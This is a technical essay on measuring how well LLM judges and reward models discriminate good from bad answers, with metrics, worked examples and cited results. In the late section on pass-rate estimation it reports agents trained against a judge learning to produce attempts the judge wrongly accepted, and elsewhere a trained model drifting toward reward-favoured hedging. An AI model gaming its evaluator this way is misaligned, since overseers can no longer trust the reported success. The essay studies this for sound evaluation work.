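Collot and colleagues also simulated choosing among three judges 100,000 times, with each judge ranking five models by how often the models broke a rule. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy on a labelled set ranked the models best in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% when the judge was chosen by accuracy and 61.7% when it was chosen by F1. This supports using balanced accuracy when the judge will compare models, but it doesn't make the metric safe for best-of-n selection, since the prompt-only judge has a balanced accuracy of 90%.

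Developers can correct squared error for imbalance in a similar way. Prati and Johari show that average squared error, calculated separately for good and bad answers, does not depend on the proportion of each. On the 1,000 answers, a constant score of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the useful judge's 0.13 if we treat its verdicts as 1 and 0. Weighting the two classes equally changes the constant score's result to 0.41 and the judge's to 0.25. But a constant score of 0.5 would also get 0.25, so this correction does not separate calibration from discrimination.

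### Error and calibration measures

The Brier score and log loss both favour Judge B over Judge A, and ECE and REL are perfect even for the constant judge.

Reporting accuracy alongside ECE can still hide a loss of discrimination. Suppose a judge gives pass/fail verdicts, half with a 90% chance of being right and half with a 50% chance, and states those figures as its confidence. Its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0. If it instead states 70% confidence in every verdict, accuracy and ECE stay the same, but users can no longer tell which verdicts are more reliable. Log loss exposes the change, rising from 0.73 to 0.88 bits. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that trivial recalibration methods like this can look state-of-the-art when researchers report only calibration error and accuracy. They recommend adding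 a measure such as log loss.

That advice works when the verdicts stay fixed and only the stated confidence changes. When an optimizer changes the judge itself, log loss can improve through better calibration alone, as it does from Judge A to Judge B.

Mean absolute error correctly puts Judge A ahead of Judge B, but it does so by rewarding extreme scores. With pass/fail labels, a judge minimizes absolute error by giving a 1 whenever an answer is more likely good than bad and a 0 otherwise. Recalibrating Judge A therefore raises its error from 0.34 to 0.42. Rounding Judge B's scores to 1 and 0 would lower its error from 0.48 to 0.40, putting it ahead of recalibrated Judge A, even though rounding adds no information about which answers are good. On a five-point scale, the same metric can instead reward scores in the middle, as it did when the judge that gave every codebase a 3 beat the original.

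### Resolution, AUC and pooled correlation

RES, AUC and the three correlations all show the loss from Judge A to Judge B. The correlations are equal in the table only because the scores and labels each have two levels. With more levels they can differ, because Pearson measures how closely the scores and labels follow a straight line, Spearman does the same for their ranks, and Kendall compares the order of pairs.

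RES alone does not detect a reversed judge, one that usually scores wrong solutions above correct ones. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on research-level maths problems, each with an expert's solution and nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. The reward model AceMath-72B was reversed, with an AUC of 0.21, and its top choice was correct only 8% of the time. The researchers point out that it had far less computation than the judges, but this would normally make scores noisier and move the AUC towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing AceMath's order would give an AUC of 0.79, about as good as the best method in the study. RES would count that information in the model's favour, although a best-of-n system could not use it.

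None of these measures exposes the prompt-only judge when they pool answers from different prompts, as examples from machine translation show. In the English–German data that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* analyses, a sentinel metric that uses only the source text has a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.262 with human ratings. It ranks 13th of 26 metrics, although its correlation among translations of the same text is zero. On Chinese–English translations, Perrella and colleagues found that such a sentinel ranked above GEMBA-MQM, a metric based on GPT-4. When they grouped translations by source text, GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first place and the sentinel fell to the bottom.

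Pooling can also invent a difference between two serious metrics. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports Spearman correlations on English–German translations from 2023:

| Metric | All translations pooled | Grouped by source text | Grouped, high-quality translations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.713 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| COMET | 0.578 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
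| BLEU | 0.193 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

XCOMET-XL's large lead over COMET disappears when the comparison is limited to translations of the same text. BLEU, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, does better here than when all texts are pooled, probably because the same BLEU score can mean different quality for different texts. The last column shows how much harder the task becomes when all the candidates are good.

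Prati and Johari give a small example of the same problem in classification. A classifier assigns scores for three labels to each of four items. One label's scores perfectly separate the items that have it from the item that doesn't, so its AUC is 1, but that label doesn't get the highest score for any item. Ranking items for one label and ranking labels for one item are different tasks, just as ranking answers across prompts differs from ranking the answers to one prompt.

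### Matching the distribution of human scores

Some developers check whether a judge uses each score about as often as people do. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Half of the labels in the test set are 1 and half are 0. Judge A's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would each have to move by 0.1, so its distance is 0.10. The random judge's distance is 0, the best possible value.

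A judge can match the distribution without reading any answer if it gives each score as often as people do. The distance is also the same for Judge A and the reversed judge, and it increases when a developer recalibrates Judge A. A calibrated judge's scores vary less than the labels unless it can predict every label, so minimizing this distance will tend to make an imperfect judge overconfident.

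The random judge is still useful as a baseline. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* draws random scores from the distribution of human scores to find the value each measure of agreement takes when scores carry no information about quality. Developers can do the same by shuffling a judge's scores among the answers. If a measure hardly changes after the shuffle, it does not test whether the right answers got the high scores.

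Score spread has the same weakness. A low spread can be a sign of trouble, since the constant judge has a spread of zero. But the random judge has the widest spread of the seven, and recalibration halves Judge A's spread without changing any of its choices. A developer who rewards spread may therefore end up with more noise.

### Consistency and use of the scale

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on several of these measures. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions from the same set of answers. The paper treats the texts or images that a judge rates as the students, and different wordings of the judge's prompt as the questions.

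The model gives each item a hidden quality θ. The probability that the judge scores it k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the hidden quality at which the judge is equally likely to score an item below k or at least k. The parameter α describes how sharply the probability of scoring at least k rises with quality. When α is high, small differences in quality produce different scores.

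The researchers tested seven models with an original prompt and three slightly altered versions, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then calculated four measures:

- Prompt consistency is how much the spread of hidden quality within each score level changes between the prompts. They treated variation below 10% as acceptable.
- Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between items and not uncertainty in the estimates. They treated 0.7 or more as acceptable.
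- Discrimination breadth is the gap in hidden quality between the judge's top-scored and bottom-scored items, divided by the same gap for human raters.
- Human alignment is the Wasserstein distance between the hidden qualities estimated from the judge and those estimated from people.

No model was acceptable on both of the first two measures for every task. Small prompt edits had little effect on some judges and a large effect on others. For summary fluency, for instance, the variation was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini.

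Marginal reliability also depended on the rating scale. When the judges rated the naturalness of chatbot conversations from 1 to 3, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. On a five-point scale, it ranged from 0.91 to 0.95, so a three-point scale may have too few scores for a judge to express the differences it can detect. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain and made some judges worse. More detailed instructions mostly improved prompt consistency rather than marginal reliability.

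This analysis tests whether a judge separates items consistently, not whether it does so correctly. The model estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently preferred bad answers could get the same marginal reliability as one that preferred good answers. A judge that sees only the prompt could also get high marginal reliability by consistently recognizing easy prompts.

This is a practical concern for image tasks, where marginal reliability was the highest in the study, at 0.80 to 0.96, but the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was close to zero. For text, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.5. Choi and colleagues found no systematic gap between text and images in the distance between distributions, so this measure did not reveal the weaker correlation for images. A wide range of scores did not indicate good judgment either. When the judges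 rated the visual quality of images that a model had edited from text instructions alone, their discrimination breadth was 3.5 to 4.4 times that of human raters.

### How to count ties

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, this equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows. A judge that orders 70% of pairs correctly then has a tau of 0.40.

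With ties, the result depends on a convention. Given one good and one bad answer to the same prompt, Judge A orders 49% of pairs correctly and 9% wrongly, and it ties on 42%. *Ties Matter* lists the versions of tau that WMT's organizers have used over the years. Three of them give very different results for our judges:

| | Ties dropped (2013) | Ties count in the total only (2014–2016) | Ties count as wrong (2010–2012, 2017–2020) |
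| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 0.69 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Judge B | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Constant or prompt-only | undefined | 0 | −1 |
| Reversed | −0.69 | −0.40 | −0.82 |

Excluding ties makes a judge with coarse scores look more accurate than it is. If a judge ties on 90% of pairs and is right on 90% of the rest, its pairwise accuracy is 90% without the ties. But a best-of-n system has to choose a response even when scores tie, and a random choice is right half of the time, so the judge would choose correctly in only 9% + 45% = 54% of cases. In Landesberg's main study, counting each tie as half correct lowered agreement from 67.6% to 55.2%.

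Counting ties as wrong is too harsh because it ranks the constant judge below the reversed judge, although choosing at random is better than usually choosing wrong. The middle column corresponds to counting each tie as half correct in pairwise accuracy, which is the average result when a system breaks ties at random.

A fourth option is to give a judge credit for a tie when the human ratings also tie. *Ties Matter* recommends this for translation metrics because as many as 53% of the pairs in its data had equal human ratings, often because neither translation contained an error. Someone who wants to know whether two translations are equally good needs a metric that can predict ties.

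For selection, however, credit for ties can give a useless judge a respectable score. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, the sentinel that had access only to the source text tied on every pair and still got 0.429, because people had also tied on 42.9% of pairs. BLEU got 0.431 and the best metric only 0.542. The measure also did poorly when the researchers entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. These came only fifth and eighth in English–German, but first and second with correlations of score differences. A best-of-n system loses nothing by picking either of two equally good candidates, so developers can leave those pairs out.

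### Prompts that disappear from the average

If a judge gives every candidate for a prompt the same score, Pearson, Spearman and the usual form of Kendall's tau are all undefined for that prompt. Software often returns "not a number" for such prompts, and researchers then leave them out of the average, even though these are the prompts on which the judge failed to tell the candidates apart.

Suppose a judge has a tau of 0.6 on each of five prompts and gives all candidates the same score on five others, where tau is undefined. The average over the defined values is 0.6. An optimizer then makes the judge more cautious, so that it separates the candidates on only the two easiest prompts, with a tau of 0.8. The average over the defined values rises to 0.8, but if undefined values are counted as zero, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.16.

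*Ties Matter* showed this effect on real data by taking Metric-X, a translation metric with continuous scores that almost never tie, and rounding its scores into a few equal-width bands. Its average correlation within source texts increased greatly. Rounding added no information, but it made the metric tie on the difficult texts, which then dropped out of the average.

Counting an undefined correlation as zero prevents this, but it also penalizes a judge for tying candidates that people rated equally. A developer can avoid both problems by leaving out only the prompts whose reference labels all tie. Both versions of the judge are then tested on the same prompts, whatever scores they give.

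### Scores that pile up near the top

A judge can use ten different scores but give most of them only rarely. Son and colleagues asked four language models to grade solutions to their maths problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the scale, while the two Qwen models, especially the larger one, gave most solutions scores close to 10. The researchers ran each judge 64 times per solution and averaged the scores. They calculated AUC separately for each problem, counting ties as half.

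| Judge | AUC | Top choice correct | Share of correct solutions in the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.714 | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.690 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.695 | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.658 | 61.3% | 72.4% |

The larger Qwen model had about the same AUC as the smaller GPT-OSS model, even though its scores were much more bunched, but its top choice was correct almost ten percentage points less often. AUC gives equal weight to every pair of correct and wrong solutions, including pairs in which both solutions rank low, while best-of-n selection depends only on which solution ranks first. Son and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores helped the Qwen model get correct solutions into the top five but made its finer distinctions less accurate. This explanation is tentative because, with about 70 problems, ten points is about seven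 problems.

Averaging 64 runs probably also hid much of the harm from bunching. Two solutions that got mostly 10s could still have averages of 9.8 and 9.6, but a single run would often have given both a 10. A developer who plans to score each answer once should measure the tie rate and recovery with single scores.

The distribution of scores can also change a lot without affecting their order much. The researchers gave the GPT-OSS judges two other prompts, one with a scale from 0 to 7 and one that asked only whether a solution was correct. The rankings from these two prompts and the original had pairwise Spearman correlations of at least 0.91. A histogram can show that a judge has little room to separate good answers, but not how well the judge ranks them.

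### Rankings of whole systems

Developers sometimes test a judge by checking whether it ranks several AI systems in the same order as people do. A judge can do well on this test even after losing much of its discrimination. Suppose 60% of one system's answers and 40% of another's are good. Judge A would pass 54% of the first system's answers and 46% of the second's, while Judge B would pass 52% and 48%. Given enough answers, both judges would rank the better system first.

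Collot and colleagues show that a judge's measured difference between two systems equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0.4 for Judge A and 0.2 for Judge B, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 8 points with Judge A and 4 with Judge B. Judge B needs about four times as many answers to detect the gap, but the ranking of the systems does not show this.

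The rule assumes the judge treats both systems' answers alike. If the two systems answer the same prompts, the prompt-only judge gives them identical averages, so it cannot rank them despite its balanced accuracy of 90%.

A judge's correlation with human ratings depends on which systems are compared. According to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), the organizers of WMT in 2019 found correlations as high as 0.9 between leading metrics and human ratings when they compared many translation systems. The correlations were much lower among the few best systems, and some were negative among the top four. A ranking that includes very weak systems is easy to get mostly right, so a high correlation on it is little evidence that a judge can detect the small differences developers usually care about.

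### The smallest set of metrics

Pairwise accuracy within prompts and REL are together enough to catch every case in the table. Pairwise accuracy, with ties counted as half, ranks Judge A above all five worse judges. It does not distinguish Judge A from its recalibrated version, but REL does. ECE would also work in place of REL, as would the Brier score if the developer uses it only to compare judges that make the same choices.

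Recovery is a better metric than pairwise accuracy when a system selects from more than two candidates. The partly reversed judge from earlier sorts answers into three equal groups, scored 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, of which 20%, 80% and 50% are good. If these shares hold for every prompt, its pairwise accuracy is 63%, better than Judge B's. But the answers it scores highest are no better than average, and it becomes more likely to pick one of these answers as the number of candidates grows. Its recovery is 27% with two candidates, 12% with four and about 1% with ten. A developer should therefore measure recovery with the same number of candidates that the system will use.

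Reporting tie rate as well helps explain a bad result. The constant, prompt-only and random judges all have a recovery of zero, but the first two tie on every pair and the random judge ties on only half. If the tie rate is high, finer scores or averaging several runs may help. If recovery is low and ties are rare, the judge's preferences have little to do with quality, and a finer scale will not help.

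## Which uses of a judge need discrimination, and which need calibration?

Recovery measures how well a judge selects answers, but developers also use judges to train models, filter answers and estimate pass rates. A fault that harms one use may not harm another. The table shows what happens if all of a judge's scores rise by the same amount, if they are multiplied by the same positive number, or if the judge loses discrimination.

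| Use | Scores all raised | Scores all multiplied | Discrimination lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n selection | No effect | No effect | Worse picks |
| GRPO training | No effect | Almost no effect | Weaker training signal |
| Pass/fail gate with a fixed threshold | Different answers pass | Different answers pass | More bad answers for each good one passed |
| Reported difference between two systems | No effect | Difference grows or shrinks | Real differences are harder to detect |
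| Estimated pass rate | Biased until error rates are measured again | Biased until error rates are measured again | More judged answers needed |

### Choosing the best answer

A judge's AUC is the chance that it picks the good answer from a randomly drawn pair of one good and one bad answer. Judge A's AUC is 0.70 and Judge B's is 0.60. For best-of-n, the two answers in each pair used to measure AUC must come from the same prompt.

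Sampling more candidates helps only up to a point. Suppose half of the candidates for a prompt are good. In a large batch, Judge A almost always gives at least one candidate its high score, and 70% of the candidates with that score are good. As the batch grows, the share of good picks therefore approaches 70% for Judge A and 60% for Judge B.

Recalibration changes none of these figures. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever scores it gives. Calibration matters only if the system also uses the score to decide whether the top-scoring answer is good enough, for example by sampling until an answer scores 0.8.

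### Rewards in reinforcement learning

If answer i in a GRPO group gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that adding a constant to every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages this formula gives. The mean rises by the same constant, so each reward's difference from the mean stays the same, and so does the standard deviation. The constant can differ between prompts, as it can in the Bradley–Terry loss. If every answer gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

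If the rewards are all multiplied by the same positive number, that number also cancels, apart from the effect of δ. Related algorithms such as RLOO subtract the average reward of the other answers but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards matters for them. The table shows the gap in average advantage between good and bad answers, for a large group in which half are good.

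| Judge | RLOO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Judge A, recalibrated | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Judge B | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |

Switching from Judge A to Judge B shrinks the gap eightfold with RLOO but only twofold with GRPO. A developer can recover part of the RLOO gap by multiplying Judge B's scores by four, which raises it to 0.16. The remaining factor of two comes from Judge B's mistakes about which answers are good, which rescaling can't fix.

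Han and colleagues encountered a nearly constant judge in practice. They trained a model to write the reasoning for coding problems, which a second, fixed model turned into code. Half of the reward came from the code's test results. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the fixed model's success rate. When a prompted Qwen model supplied the quality score, it gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. If those scores were independent, all eight samples would get full marks in about 69% of groups of eight.

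The trained system solved 51.5% of the test problems with this judge, 54.9% with a purpose-trained reward model, and 52.3% when test results were the only reward. The judge's many ties probably contributed to the lower result, but the reward model had also learned from thousands of examples of flawed reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ties.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accounted for the same property of GRPO in *SeekJudge*. Their judge scores AI agents' attempts at tasks on a computer. Two of its seven scores describe whether the task itself is feasible and whether it is ambiguous. These two scores can help when the judge compares attempts at different tasks, but they are the same for every attempt at one task, so the researchers dropped them from the reward for GRPO.

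### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues asked why more accurate reward models do not always train better language models. They answer that accuracy counts only how many pairs of answers a reward model orders correctly and ignores how far apart the rewards are. They therefore also measure reward variance, the variance of the rewards across answers that the language model is likely to give to one prompt.

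They prove that if this variance is low, training is slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound that grows as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the bound tenfold. When the variance is low, the gradient, which determines the size of each training step, is close to zero. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot increase quickly during training.

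A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same reward to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. Under simplified assumptions, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can take arbitrarily long, while training with a reward model that misorders almost every pair can be fast if it gives a much higher reward to one good answer.

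They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, using ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of true human preferences. They also made a version of ArmoRM that ranked answers the same way but with smaller differences between their scores, and trained five reward models of their own. The table includes two of these five.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Reward variance |
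| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on answers from an existing dataset | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 0.256 |
| ArmoRM with reduced differences | 100% | 0.111 |

The version with reduced differences raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. One imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM for the first couple of passes through the data. This advantage was temporary because, with longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

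After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because the experiment covered only about half a dozen reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

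High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another. A developer should therefore measure a judge's discrimination on answers from the model that the judge will be used to train.

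These results apply most directly to algorithms like RLOO. GRPO rescales the rewards in every group, so low variance should do less harm there unless the differences are so small that δ or random variation in the scores outweighs them. Rounding would also do harm when it turns differences into ties, because rescaling cannot restore them.

Scale can also matter because many training methods penalize a model for drifting from its original version, with the strength of the penalty set by β. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) uses the standard result that the best model under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1, but rescaling the rewards changes the model. If β is 0.2, Judge A's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 shift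 the odds between two answers by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. After recalibration to 0.7 and 0.3, the factor is e², or about 7. Halving β would restore the original effect.

Balashankar and colleagues also train on a "calibrated reward", which is the share of the original model's answers to the same prompt that an answer beats. This differs from calibration in weather forecasting, since a bad answer to a hard prompt can get 0.99 if nearly all the others are worse. Training on this reward matched or beat established methods in how often the new model's answers beat the original's. Reinforcement learning can evidently work without scores that match the actual chance of success, as long as the order within each prompt is informative.

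### Pass/fail gates

A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would pass half of the answers with Judge A's scores but none with Judge B's, which never exceed 0.6. Developers who replace a judge with an optimized version have to choose the threshold again, even if the new version is better.

A team with enough labelled answers can choose a gate's threshold by measuring the share of good answers among those that pass, so the judge's scores need not be calibrated. But the judge's discrimination limits how far any threshold can raise that share. On a test set where half of the answers are good, a gate can raise it to 70% with Judge A and to 60% with Judge B.

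Wan and colleagues used a single threshold for two models in the same judging framework. On a set of recorded web tasks, the model without special training passed 90.1% of the successful attempts, but only 46.3% of the attempts it passed were successful. For the model trained as a judge, the figures were 79.2% and 74.2%. The trained model may well discriminate better, but a stricter threshold could produce part of the same change, as with Weaver's judges.

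### Reporting the size of an improvement

Adding the same amount to every score does not change the difference between two systems' averages, but stretching the scale does. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) gives an example. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, usually with meaningless variable names. Asjad had a language model rewrite this code to make it readable, and an LLM judge rated both versions from 1 to 5. A person who did not know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of these pairs.

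| Overall usefulness | Original | Rewritten | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| LLM judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.77, and both the judge and the human preferred the rewritten version in at least 18 of the 20 pairs. But the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. Most of the disagreement was about the original code, which the judge rated 1.7 points lower than the human did.

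A developer who only wants to know which version is better could use either set of ratings. Someone deciding whether the rewrite is worth doing needs to know the size of the improvement, and the two sets differ on that. Asjad recommends checking whether judges match people on the size of differences as well as on ranking.

The study does not show which rating is closer to the truth. It had a single human rater with no experience in reverse engineering, who gave the same overall rating only a quarter of the time when shown a pair again. The correlation of 0.77 is also weak evidence of fine discrimination. It pools original and rewritten code, so a judge could do well just by recognizing which code had been rewritten.

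### Estimating a pass rate

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a system's answers are good. Call that share θ. The judge passes a share of the good answers equal to its sensitivity and a share of the bad ones equal to 1 − specificity, so the overall share it passes is

q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

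Both of Judge A's rates are 0.7. If 80% of a system's answers are good, Judge A passes 62%, and the correction recovers (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 80%. Judge B, with rates of 0.6, passes 56%, and the correction again gives 80%.

Averaging calibrated scores would underestimate the share of good answers here. Judge B is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the answers are good. On the system with 80% good answers, its average score is 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.51. Recalibrated Judge A averages only slightly higher, at 0.55. Unlike calibration, sensitivity and specificity can carry over to a system with a different share of good answers, provided the judge treats both systems' answers alike.

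The correction makes random error larger. If the error rates are known, the variance of the estimate from n judged answers is

q(1 − q) / n × 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The last factor is 6.25 for Judge A and 25 for Judge B. Judge B therefore needs four times as many judged answers as Judge A for the same precision when half of the answers are good, and about four times as many at most other pass rates.

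In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work out how much precision this costs. The result depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which is 0.16 for Judge A and 0.04 for Judge B when half of the answers are good. With n_H human labels and n_J answers that only the judge has labelled, the variance from human labels alone is

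- divided by 1 + (n_J / n_H)ρ² if the error rates are known.
- multiplied by 1 − ρ² × n_J / (n_H + n_J) if the same human labels must also supply the error rates.

The table gives the standard error of the estimated pass rate, in percentage points, when half of the answers are good.

| Labels | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 human labels only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 judged answers added, error rates known | 1.2 | 2.2 |
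| 10,000 judged answers added, error rates estimated | 4.6 | 4.9 |

If the error rates are unknown, even unlimited judged answers reduce the variance by at most 16% with Judge A and 4% with Judge B. In that case, judging more answers with Judge B cannot make up for its weaker discrimination.

Shen and colleagues make somewhat better use of a small number of labels by restricting the error rates to a plausible range. This introduces a small bias, but in their tests it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and restricting the error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

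Error rates can also change during training. Wan and colleagues trained agents with another judge, CUAJudge, as the reward and checked the same attempts with fixed rules. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose 30.1 percentage points according to the judge but only 5.1 according to the rules. The rules make mistakes too, but the growing gap suggests the agents had learned to produce attempts that the judge wrongly accepted. A correction based on error rates from the start of training would not have accounted for this change.

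### Are the finer distinctions only noise?

A judge may score two answers differently for reasons unrelated to quality. An optimizer that merges those scores does no harm and may even help, unlike in the uses discussed so far, where more discrimination was always better.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reward model scoring equally correct answers very differently. The prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, and the reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, −15.4 to Juan Sebastián Cabal and −19.3 to Robert Farah. In a GRPO group of these four answers, the advantages would be about 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.2, so training would teach the policy to avoid Cabal and Farah, although both are correct.

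Their reply to Razin and colleagues is that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. Differences in reward between better and worse answers help the model learn, while differences between equally good answers teach it arbitrary preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two things:

- Discriminative ability is how often the better of two unequal answers gets a clearly higher reward.
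- Specificity is how often two equally good answers get nearly the same reward. (This differs from the usual meaning, the share of bad answers that a judge rejects.)

The theory assumes that quality comes in a few distinct levels, and that irrelevant features shift the reward by less than half the distance between levels. Such a reward model orders every unequal pair correctly but almost never gives equal answers the same reward. Treating small differences as ties helps only partly, because a tolerance wide enough to cover the noise also hides some real differences. With two quality levels and evenly distributed noise, no tolerance can raise the average of discriminative ability and specificity above 5/6. Cutting the scale halfway between the levels, and treating rewards on the same side as equal, raises both to 1.

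The result depends on the levels not overlapping. If quality varies continuously, or the noise is larger, any cut will also merge some answers that really differ.

For real reward models, the researchers estimate which differences to ignore. They score each answer four times with a random 2% of the network's activity switched off, group answers whose rewards are probably close, and replace the rewards with the rank of each group. They tested this on prompts with several correct answers:

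| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 |

Every model lost some real distinctions, and GRM lost many. Viswanathan and colleagues then used both versions of each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. Grouping the rewards improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never worsened it by that much.

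That standard is loose, since each setting had only three runs. In one comparison that counted as no change, the average score on maths problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run had failed. Some of the gains were also just smaller losses relative to the untrained model. With GRM and a weak penalty for drift, the model solved 47.2% of the maths problems before training, 39.5% after training with the original rewards, and 45.9% after training with grouped ones.

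A separate experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences, 80% of which favoured correct answers and 20% of which favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the reward model's raw rewards hedged more and more, and its answers eventually became less correct. Grouping the rewards largely prevented this.

Wan and colleagues also found no clear benefit from finer scores alone. Agents trained with a pass/fail reward succeeded on 35.9% of test tasks, compared with 33.6% for agents trained with a continuous reward. This difference is about as large as the normal variation between runs. Adding scores for the individual steps of each attempt raised the success rate to 38.8%, possibly because these scores contained new information.

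The objection is therefore serious for reinforcement learning, where a small arbitrary preference can build up over thousands of updates. It matters much less for best-of-n selection, because choosing arbitrarily between equally good answers does not make the result worse.

### Telling lost noise from lost signal

A developer can find out which kind of distinction an optimizer has removed by collecting pairs of answers to the same prompt that the old judge scored differently and the new judge scores the same. People who see neither judge's scores then say which answer is better, or that the two are equal.

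If the old judge's preferences were noise, they should be right about half the time on pairs that only the new judge ties, leaving out pairs that people call equal. A clearly higher rate means that the optimizer removed real information. For example, if Judge B were made by randomly switching a quarter of Judge A's scores, Judge A would be right on about 84% of the good–bad pairs that only Judge B ties. It takes about 200 pairs to reliably distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 50%.

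The share of pairs that people call equal shows how often the old judge ranked one above the other when neither was better. If people call most of the pairs equal, the new judge's ties are mostly an improvement for training.

The labels should be new, because the optimizer may have fitted the judge to the old ones. They should also combine several people's opinions, since random labeling mistakes pull the old judge's measured success rate towards 50% and make real information look like noise. If the old judge is right on 70% of pairs and a fifth of the labels are wrong, it will appear right on only 62%.

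Running the old judge several times is not a substitute for labels, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

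## How can a judge be optimized without losing discrimination?

The safest approach is to choose the judge's prompt or weights by how well it ranks answers to the same user prompt, and to correct its scores afterwards. This requires measuring discrimination before and after each change, often with only a few hundred labels. The usual estimates of REL and RES can be badly wrong with so few.

### Estimating REL and RES from a small sample

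Suppose a judge gives random scores from 1 to 10, and a developer labels 200 of the answers it scored, half of them good. The true share of good answers is 50% at every score, so the true RES is 0. But each score has only about 20 labelled answers. By chance, 13 may be good at one score and 8 at another, and the formula counts this difference as resolution. The estimated RES averages 0.011, slightly more than Judge B's true RES of 0.01.

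With N labelled answers, chance raises the estimate of REL by an average of

Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) / N

and changes the estimate of RES by

[Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) − b(1 − b)] / N

Both sums run over the score levels, so a judge that uses more levels has a larger error. If an optimizer makes a judge use ten scores instead of three, its RES can appear to rise even if the extra scores mean nothing.

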